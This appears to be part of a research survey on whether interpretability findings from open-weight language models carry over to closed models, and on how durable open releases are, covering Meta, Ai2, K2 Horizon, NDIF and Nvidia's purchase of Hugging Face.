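| Size of the change in activation | 0.843 | – |
| Alignment of the change with the answer direction | 0.201 | – |
| One model's attention with the other's deletion effects | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Across the 55 pairs of models, the medians were 0.718 for prediction and 0.451 for attribution, and prediction was higher in every pair. With the other benchmarks included, prediction was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement, since even the noisiest pair of models could have reached 0.913.

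The attention figures suggest that similar internals are not proof of a similar mechanism. Models attended to the same sentences, but this hardly predicted which deletions would change another model's answer. The comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage because attention is never negative, while a sentence can push an answer either way. Attention better predicted the size of an effect regardless of its direction, with an $r^2$ of 0.20.

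The high agreement on the size of activation changes arises partly because deleting an instruction changes every model's activations a great deal, whatever the question. Among sentences from the passage, agreement on size was 0.599. For these sentences, however, an open model's activation changes did help predict how strongly another model's answer would respond, with an $r^2$ of 0.425.

### Why the gap can close or reverse

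Chlenski and colleagues say their main result is that models which agree on an answer often disagree on the reason. They also found that the size of this gap depends on how one groups the questions.

Two models judge whether restaurant reviews are favourable. Three favourable reviews contain the words "tasty", "friendly" and "cheap", each time in different sentences. Assume that only these words matter and that their effects add up. The table shows the drop in log-odds from deleting each word.

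| Review | A: tasty, friendly, cheap | A's log-odds | B: tasty, friendly, cheap | B's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 5 | 4, 3, 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 5, 1, 0 | 6 | 3, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 1 | 7 | 3, 4, 0 | 7 |

On review 3, the models give the same answer with the same confidence, but A relies most on "tasty" and B on "friendly". If we add three unfavourable reviews with the opposite words and the signs of the numbers reversed, $r^2$ over all six reviews is 0.93 for the log-odds and 0.79 for the deletion effects, so the models' answers seem to match more closely than their reasons.

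Nearly all the agreement on log-odds comes from the difference between good and bad reviews. Among the three favourable reviews, A's log-odds rise from 5 to 7 while B's go from 7 to 4 and back, and $r^2$ is 0. For the deletion effects, $r^2$ is still 0.54, because both models rely heavily on "tasty" and hardly at all on "cheap". Limiting the comparison to favourable reviews therefore reverses which measure shows more agreement, even though the models are the same.

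The same thing happened on BoolQ:

| Questions | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer is "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer is "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Attribution changes little when the team separates true from false questions, because each deletion effect compares a question with a shortened version of itself. A general lean towards "true" or "false" cancels out. (In the invented example the deletion effects do agree less within one group, because every word there favours the correct answer.)

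The reversal doesn't prove that models agree more on reasons than on answers. Among questions that both models get right and that share the same correct answer, the log-odds all have the same sign, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The original gap isn't a fair comparison either, because the easy distinction between true and false raises prediction fidelity. The attribution figures are informative on their own, since an open model's deletion effects account for about 40% of the variation in an API model's on a typical pair.

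### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

Questions differ widely around the 40% average. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to predict when an open model would be a good guide, using Qwen 2.5 14B as the surrogate for GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the same sentence had the most influence on both models 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. On the remaining questions, the two models matched only 47% of the time.

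The pattern held for the other five API models, and with Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the good cases. In most of the good cases, Qwen answered "true". A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a false answer may depend on something the passage leaves out, in which case there is no sentence to delete.

A surrogate was least useful for explaining mistakes. When an API model was wrong and Qwen was right, the same sentence was most influential for both models in only 40–49% of the top third of questions, no better than in the rest. Someone investigating a closed model because it did something unusual will often be in this position.

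Even a perfect match would not show that the fourth condition holds, because deletions show only which part of the input mattered. Two models could rely on the same sentence but process it through different circuits. The API models also changed during the study. Gemini gave identical results in five repeated runs, but its deletion effects correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier.

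### What counts as the same mechanism

The fourth condition says "in the same way", which can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five kinds of correspondence between models:

- **Functional:** both models have components that do the same job.
- **Positional:** the components are in similar places, such as layer 3 or the middle layers.
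- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relational:** they connect to other components in similar ways. An induction head, for example, works with a head in an earlier layer that looks at the previous token.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions in the space of weights or activations.

A claim can hold for one of these correspondences and fail for another. Trott thinks function is probably the only correspondence that two circuits must have to count as doing the same thing, and that the others make the claim stronger and more precise.

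For a first test, Trott chose heads that look at the previous token, because they are simple and any language model could use them. The subjects were nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, which are available because of PolyPythias. Trott gave each model English stories at 16 checkpoints and measured the average share of attention that head $h$ pays to the token just before the current one:

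$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the one before it.

The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, around step 1,000, after about 2 billion training tokens. The curves for different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 within one model size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The heads' position was less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

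Trott deliberately chose an easy case, comparing models with similar designs and the same training data. Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't test whether they affect the models' outputs. If even these heads appear in different layers in different models, researchers have little reason to expect a more complicated circuit to be in the same place in another company's model.

One objection is that hardly any developers release seeds and checkpoints, so researchers can't apply the theory to most models. Trott replies that the situation is even worse, because companies train models for their own purposes and the available ones are not a representative sample of possible models. The question still matters, even if it is hard to answer. Researchers can already use Pythia and OLMo 2, and some studies, such as comparisons of positions or connections, require only finished weights. Trott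 also calls for more open models trained under controlled conditions.

The reply is convincing for open models, but outsiders can't directly check any of the five correspondences in a closed model. They can only look for outward signs of a shared function, as Chlenski and colleagues did with deletions.

### From GPT-2 and Pythia to Llama

Researchers can use findings from older models to predict the internals of Llama 3.1 8B and then check the prediction, which they can't do with Claude. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, by a team at the University of Amsterdam, repeated experiments by Ortu and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete by copying "Google" or recalling "Apple". Ortu and colleagues had found that a few attention heads in GPT-2 Small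 and Pythia 6.9B largely decide the outcome, mainly by strengthening or weakening the copying.

The team confirmed this in both models. In GPT-2 Small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

Llama also had competing tendencies to copy and to recall, and the false word's position again carried the information for copying. But the team found only one head that contributed strongly to the false answer. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that contributed most to the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The general description of the mechanism carried over to Llama, but the specialised heads and the means of controlling them did not.

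Llama may spread the computation over more components. The team may also have missed the important heads, because it searched with the logit lens, which other researchers have found unreliable in larger models. About half of the final score for both answers appeared only in Llama's last layer, and the team couldn't explain why. Without a second method, the result is weak evidence that such heads don't exist.

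The original result was part of the problem. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many named a product whose name includes its maker's, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". Boosting the two GPT-2 heads made true answers the majority in only three subject areas. Rewording the second sentence as a question also raised true answers to about 50%, without changing the model's internals. The finding therefore depended on the prompts, and so had partly failed the first condition before anyone tried it on a new model.

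### Tests across sizes, families and chat training

Other results are more favourable to shared mechanisms. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They gave every attention head and MLP in the smaller model a score for its importance to a task, and trained a table of weights $W$ to convert these scores into scores for the larger model:

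$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}}\,W$$

They trained $W$ on five tasks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each of the six. From Llama-3 1B to 3B, the predicted circuits had an average CPR of 0.44. CPR is the *MIB* benchmark's measure of how well a circuit performs without the rest of the model. Circuits the team found directly in the larger model with a standard approximation scored 0.38, and a random conversion scored 0.25. Scrambling the small model's scores lowered the average to about 0.30, so most of the improvement over the random conversion depended on information from the smaller circuit.

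The predictions got worse as the difference in size between the models grew, and they were much worse for Qwen 2.5. The results are evidence that models of one family share something, but outsiders can't use the method to find it in closed models like GPT or Claude, because training $W$ requires intervening on the larger model's activations.

Shao and colleagues also summarise earlier evidence that models share mechanisms. Tigges and colleagues found similar algorithms across model sizes and training checkpoints, though different components carried them out. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning often strengthens a mechanism the model already has rather than replacing it, which is encouraging for researchers who study base models to learn about chat models.

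But chat training can change how a model behaves on a task, and a surrogate then fails the third condition. When Chlenski and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Qwen 2.5, the base models barely distinguished true from false questions at any size, with log-odds near zero on both. The chat models separated the two, and larger ones did so more clearly. The base models are therefore poor surrogates for the chat models on these prompts.

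Differences between families are harder to judge. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports how many connections two models' circuits share, as a fraction of all the connections in either. For modular arithmetic, the overlap was 0.82 between a small and a large Llama and 0.68 between GPT-2 and Llama. For factual questions, it was 0.74 and 0.49, respectively. These results suggest that circuits overlap more within a family than between families, and more on arithmetic than on facts. But the figures depend on matching features by how similarly they activate, and circuits with similar connections don't always explain behaviour equally well.

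*What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models and found that both had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts. However, the models processed these concepts in different layers, and the circuits developed differently from layer to layer. With only two models, the researchers couldn't tell whether architecture, training text or starting weights caused the differences.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits for the same tasks in three kinds of model with about a billion parameters. It warns that, if this continues at larger sizes, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, but nobody outside the labs can test this. A companion paper found that induction heads and previous-token heads did form at a similar point in all three models, within the first 0.3–2% of training. This fits Trott's result for Pythia (step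 1,000 is about 0.7% of its training).

A particular circuit may not be unique even within one model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and set their activations to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. The model then preferred the middle step, Simba in this example, to the right answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

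The same kind of intervention therefore succeeded in three families. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Among the questions where the full group had changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Someone who called one of these subsets "the circuit" would have had no reason to expect an exact counterpart in another model. The evidence comes from a preprint on small models, and part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from unrelated questions also reduced the preference for the right answer.

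### Which claims carry over best

Methods have transferred best. Researchers have used activation patching on many models, and they applied sparse autoencoders and transcoders to small public models and later to Claude. But a method can run on a new model and still give misleading results, as the logit lens may have done on Llama, so researchers have to validate it on each new model.

It is reasonable to expect that a closed transformer shares some general mechanisms with open ones, such as induction heads, competition between copying and recall, and a direction in its activations that affects refusal. The case is strongest for simple operations that help any model predict text and that researchers have found in several unrelated model families. It is weaker for behaviour that depends on a company's own fine-tuning, because open models may have learned that behaviour from different examples.

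Claims about particular circuits and features transfer least well from open models to closed ones. A head with a given function can appear in a different layer when the random seed changes, and many of the latents in a dictionary can change too. A statement such as "head 7 in layer 10 suppresses copying" therefore describes one model. An explanation of why a model behaved as it did on one occasion is also specific to that model, and this is often what people most want to know about a closed model.

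Researchers who make a claim about a closed model can at least state what kind of claim it is and test the surrogate on the relevant prompts. Chlenski and colleagues recommend reporting both prediction and attribution fidelity, which can be measured from log-probabilities alone. For Claude and GPT-5, researchers would have to estimate both by sampling many answers to each prompt, with and without each of its sentences.

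## What happens if suppliers stop releasing, and what could replace them?

A circuit or dictionary from one model seldom carries over to the next, so researchers need new releases to keep up with the models people use. Suppliers decide whether to provide them. If a supplier stops, researchers lose access to its future models but keep most of what they already have.

### What a supplier can and cannot take back

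A supplier can't delete weights from a university's disks, and storing weights is cheap compared with running them. The eight Pythia sizes have 24.7 billion parameters between them. At two bytes per parameter, all 154 checkpoints of one set take up

$$154 \times 24.7 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 7.6 \text{ terabytes}$$

which fits on one large hard disk. Training data is harder to keep. The 22-trillion-token collection behind K2 Horizon, a university-built family discussed below, comes to something like 90 terabytes at four bytes per token. Groups are therefore more likely to hold copies of a model than of the text it learned from.

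The licence also affects whether a group can keep using a model. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, so a group can keep modifying and sharing a model released under it even if the supplier changes its mind. Meta's Llama licences let Meta end the agreement if a user breaks the terms.

After a release, a supplier can take down the public copy, which leaves newcomers dependent on whoever saved one. It can also stop fixing mistakes, adding sizes or making dictionaries. Gemma 4, for example, has no Gemma Scope dictionaries.

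The models researchers already have would also resemble the ones in use less and less. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If every supplier had stopped releasing models then, the newest open model would be more than two years behind by 2028.

Many interpretability groups might not notice at first if releases stopped. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at 184 interpretability papers and recorded how well the largest open-weight model in each did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, though much better open models were available for part of that period. The researchers suspect that hardware and engineering difficulties held people back, along with an earlier shortage of good models.

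If releases stopped, researchers limited to the models of 2026 would be as poorly placed to study behaviours that first appeared in later models as GPT-2 users were to study refusal.

### Meta closed its best model, then opened a smaller one

Researchers used Meta's Llama more than any other open-weight family in 2024. On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first reasoning model, but did not release the weights. According to Fortune (2026), the public could use the model through Meta's app and website, but only selected partners got API access, in a "private preview". Outsiders therefore had less access to Muse Spark than to competitors' paid models. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

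On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive published a 6,500-word essay with the release. A day later, eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to release weights for a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks".

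For interpretability researchers, Muse Glimmer is in some ways better than Llama. Its weights take up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU with some room for activations. It also comes under Apache 2.0, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calls a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". A group can publish an altered copy, or train another model on Glimmer's answers, without following the naming rule that Meta attached to Llama 3.1.

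But the dictionaries that outside groups made for Llama 3.1 won't fit Glimmer. Meta also distilled Glimmer from a larger model, Muse (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026), so it learned partly by imitating that model. If Glimmer behaves strangely, the behaviour may have come from Muse, and researchers would need Muse's weights to check.

### Do open releases rest on temporary motives?

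In *Open Weight Durability*, a blogger who used to train small generative models argues that open weights depend on conditions that could change. Training a large model is extremely expensive, and the blogger thinks no company recovers the cost from the models it gives away. In the blogger's view, companies release them anyway because investors are overspending on AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead, open models bring prestige, and regulation is lax. The blogger doubts that a Chinese developer would publish the weights of a model that overtook Claude and GPT, and says Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead.

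Companies sometimes answer that they profit from releasing models because outsiders build useful software around them. The blogger thinks this was true a few years ago, when volunteers were writing the basic programs for running and fine-tuning models. Now most models work with the same software, so a company gains much less by releasing its own model.

In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson adds evidence from before Meta's return. Alibaba increasingly released models first on its API, and some variants only there. Licences were also becoming more restrictive. The licence for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. DeepSeek, however, made its licence more permissive.

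The licence changes hardly affect universities, which don't have products of that size. Withheld models do affect them, but suppliers have continued to release many large models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* compares IFM's flagship with four other open-weight models of 428 to 975 billion parameters, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

These releases are consistent with the argument about motives, which implies that companies will release models as long as they trail the leaders and have investment. OpenAI and Anthropic are still ahead. Better evidence against the argument would be a company that published its best model after taking the lead, or one that kept publishing after investment ran out. Neither has happened yet.

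The argument is also mainly about the most capable models, which few academics can run. A company gives up less by releasing a model that doesn't compete with the one it sells. For years Google has released Gemma models while keeping Gemini closed, and Meta's release of Glimmer four months after Muse Spark looks similar. If other companies did the same, most university groups could carry on much as they do now, but they would lose the large open models that are the best surrogates for closed ones.

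### Ai2 and the price of scale

Ai2 has no flagship to protect, but it has to raise money. In March 2026, it announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after two and a half years. Peter Clark, a founding member, took over while the board looked for a successor. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money.

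Hilf also said that work on OLMo would continue and that Ai2's plans for 2026 were fully funded. Much of Ai2's money comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, which belongs to the estate and family interests of the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Ai2 has since released Olmicro, a suite of small models, the largest of which has 2.7 billion parameters. Many training experiments need small models, and the release doesn't prove that Ai2 has given up on large ones. But Hilf's remarks suggest that researchers shouldn't count on Ai2 for a fully open model the size of Qwen3.8-Max.

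Public money now pays for part of Ai2's work. Ai2 (2025) announced in August 2025 that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) would contribute $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a five-year project. That averages about $30 million a year. Researchers at the University of Hawai'i at Hilo and the universities of Washington, New Hampshire and New Mexico are also taking part.

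Ai2's cluster of Nvidia B300 chips, managed by the company Cirrascale, began operating in May 2026. *Open by design* (Ai2, 2026) lists the results so far, including Molmo 2, a model for images and video, and Olmo Hybrid, which mixes attention with recurrent layers and in some cases needs only about half as much training data as earlier models. Ai2 promises outsiders mainly the cluster's products, such as models, data and checkpoints, so a group that wants a training run Ai2 hasn't planned still has to find its own chips.

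Ai2 also gives a useful figure for anyone hoping to replace a supplier. In some cases, it estimates, 82% of the computing in a training effort goes into exploration, and only 18% into the final model. If the final run takes $C$, the whole effort takes

$$\frac{C}{1 - 0.82} \approx 5.6\,C$$

A newcomer who can read about failed experiments may avoid some of this cost. They can learn very little from the weights alone about what the developer tried and rejected.

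### Models from universities: K2 Horizon, Apertus and Marin

On 3 September 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a set of six models. They range from 0.9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a watch, to 375 billion. The licence is Apache 2.0, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). Eric Xing, IFM's founder and the university's president, told Reuters in a story CNA published that he wanted to set "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like".

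The institute had made an earlier attempt in December 2025, when *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) presented a fully open model and reported that it outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

K2 Horizon was at first less open than the headlines suggested. On 4 September, KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) reported that the promised training data was still missing. An early version of the flagship's description on Hugging Face confirmed that IFM had published only the flagship's final weights, and promised that the checkpoints, data and training code would follow. For a smaller model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* described all of these as already public. By mid-November, Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, listed checkpoints from every stage, pretraining data, training logs and all the code among the released materials. Anyone planning a study around a particular checkpoint should still check that it is available.

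Four of the six models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Researchers can therefore compare models of different sizes while keeping the training text the same, as they can with Pythia but not so easily with Olmicro. They can also compare a dense model, which uses nearly all its parameters on every token, with a sparse one, which uses only a few of its parts for each token. According to Xing, a sparse model with 36 billion parameters nearly matches the dense 32-billion one trained on the same data, though it uses only about a seventh as many parameters per token. An interpretability group could study whether the two models compute the same answer in the same way.

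That comparison will need some new tools. Attention in the sparse model is also partly sparse, because the model selects which set of weights computes the information that an attention head passes on. Researchers may therefore need a separate description of what a head copies for each set of weights. This follows from the design, and testing it would make a good first experiment.

IFM's software used language models to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text. A researcher who traced a bias to some of these passages would then need to find out why another model wrote them that way, much as researchers traced OLMo 2's harmful answers to GPT-4o's grading. IFM documents how it produced the text, which at least makes such a search possible.

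How much would it take to build another K2 Horizon? A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If the 32-billion model read the whole collection once, its pretraining took about

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (22 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. An H100 chip in practice manages perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ a second, which gives about 2.9 million GPU-hours. A typical academic with four such chips would need more than 80 years. With exploration at Ai2's rate, the total rises to about 16 million GPU-hours, for one of six models. This is a rough estimate, but it shows why a university can do this only with a sponsor.

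MBZUAI has a wealthy backer in the Abu Dhabi government, which founded the university. The National describes AI as part of the country's effort to diversify its economy away from oil and gas. A government that wants to become known for AI has a good reason to pay for open models, at least for now. But it could stop releasing them if it decides that it is well known enough, or that its best model is worth keeping to itself. The blogger's argument about companies applies here too, though the motive is national standing instead of market share.

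Two other university projects rely on different sponsors. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published its checkpoints, its training code and the means to rebuild its data. They trained it on a public supercomputer, and Swiss taxpayers paid for much of the project. Marin, led by researchers at Stanford, has trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters and records its experiments in public while they are still running, including the ones that fail. These records help with the exploratory work that is missing from most releases. Google provides Marin with computing time on its own chips, so Marin also depends on a company, though not the one Ai2 depends on.

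Some companies are also preparing for a shortage of released models. The French cloud provider OVHcloud trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olala mini, on European supercomputers. OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, says in ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* that the company "cannot simply rely on the generosity of certain labs", and that training has become 20 times cheaper in three years. He is promoting a product, and he doesn't say what kind of model the comparison is based on. If he is roughly right, universities will find it easier to train models like today's. They won't necessarily catch up with the best models, because the leading companies benefit from lower prices too.

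Olala's planned release consists of weights, technical specifications and documents for the EU's AI Act. It could replace a small Llama in a patching experiment, but it won't include the training text, so it couldn't replace OLMo in a study of where a behaviour comes from.

### How an experiment runs on a model somewhere else

None of this helps a group that can't fit the model into memory. Such a group can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service that *PatchLens* runs on. A team at Northeastern University leads NDIF, and researchers write their experiments with a free library called NNsight.

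Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it with an edit to Llama 3.1 8B. Given the words "The truth is the", the model would normally continue with "truth". The edit sets three numbers inside one layer to 10, and the model continues with "lie". On NDIF, the experiment runs like this:

1. NNsight downloads an outline of the model from Hugging Face. The outline contains the layers and their sizes but no weights, so it fits on a laptop. If the supplier restricts access to the model, the researcher must already have permission to download it.
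2. The researcher writes a few lines of ordinary Python that name the layer, the three positions and the new value, and mark the model's output for saving.
3. NNsight doesn't carry out these lines immediately. It turns them into a graph of operations, with links that show where the experiment reads a value from the model and where it writes one back. It can also check on the laptop that the sizes match.
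4. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.
5. NDIF passes the graph to a copy of the model that is already running. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to its own share of the weights.
6. The model processes the prompt as far as the chosen layer. The server overwrites the three numbers and lets the remaining layers continue from there.
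7. The server returns whatever the researcher marked for saving and discards the rest.

The Colosseum patch works the same way, except that the server also has to read an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt first. An edit in a graph can't use a value that depends on that edit. For example, a researcher can't read layer 30 and use the result to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 comes first. They would have to save the result and start a second run.

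Researchers who don't know each other can share one model because they send the server a graph instead of a program. Each edit lasts only for the run that includes it, and the weights on the server don't change. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a system that Anthropic built for its own staff. Garçon runs any code a researcher writes, which is unsafe on a shared model, so every user needs a separate copy. A company can afford these copies more easily than a university service can.

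The team timed activation patching on a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. When researchers ran models on their own machines, larger models took longer to load. On NDIF the model was already loaded, so running it remotely added only a roughly constant communication delay. Remote experiments were faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. The team also ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B.

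NDIF works best when the question is large and the answer is small. For a patch, the server can calculate the effect and return one number. Training a dictionary at home is the opposite case. Each activation in Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 numbers, so at two bytes each, 8 billion tokens from a single layer come to

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 262 \text{ terabytes}$$

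The transfer would take about 50 days at 60 megabytes a second, the network speed in one of the team's tests. NNsight also supports training loops, so a group could in principle train the dictionary on the server, but this would occupy a shared model for a long time while others waited.

Researchers can use only the models that NDIF hosts, and only if the supplier already lets them download those models. The service therefore helps universities that lack hardware, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models. If suppliers stopped publishing weights, NDIF would be a good way to study the models released before then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a company could adopt the same design for a closed model without revealing its parameters, and they encourage companies to do so.

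NSF also funds NDIF, which gets most of its computing from DeltaAI, a machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. NDIF's software is public, so another country or university could set up its own version, but it would need enough GPUs to keep large models loaded even when nobody is using them.

### Nvidia and the place where the files are kept

Several of these replacements involve Nvidia, which pays for half of OMAI, supplies the chips and releases large open-weight models of its own. *Open Weight Durability* presents it as a more reliable supplier than most, because people who run open models need chips. That gives Nvidia a reason to release final weights, but less reason to pay for the checkpoints and training data that OMAI adds, because people who download only the final weights also need chips.

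On 3 September 2026, the same day as the K2 Horizon release, NVIDIA confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 85 times the budget of OMAI. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, including most of the models and dictionaries that interpretability researchers use.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that commentators were sceptical. Nvidia could keep the promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, Hugging Face and Nvidia had both signed the July 2026 letter on open weights.

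Spending $12.93 billion on an open library and then closing it would make little sense for Nvidia. Academics have more reason to worry about smaller changes, such as limits on free storage or downloads. A company could impose these for ordinary commercial reasons, and they would be hardest on projects with many files and no revenue, such as PolyPythias, which added about 7,000 checkpoints.

Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice has been asking how it would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department often asks such questions about mergers, and they may not lead to any action.

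Even NDIF relies on Hugging Face to check whether a researcher may use a model. A change in how the site grants access could interrupt experiments on weights that NDIF already has in memory. This dependence would be much easier to remove than the need for chips. NDIF's developers could check permissions some other way, and suppliers can publish their files in more than one place. IFM already does this with K2 Horizon, according to The National, which lists the institute's own repository among the sites that offer the model.
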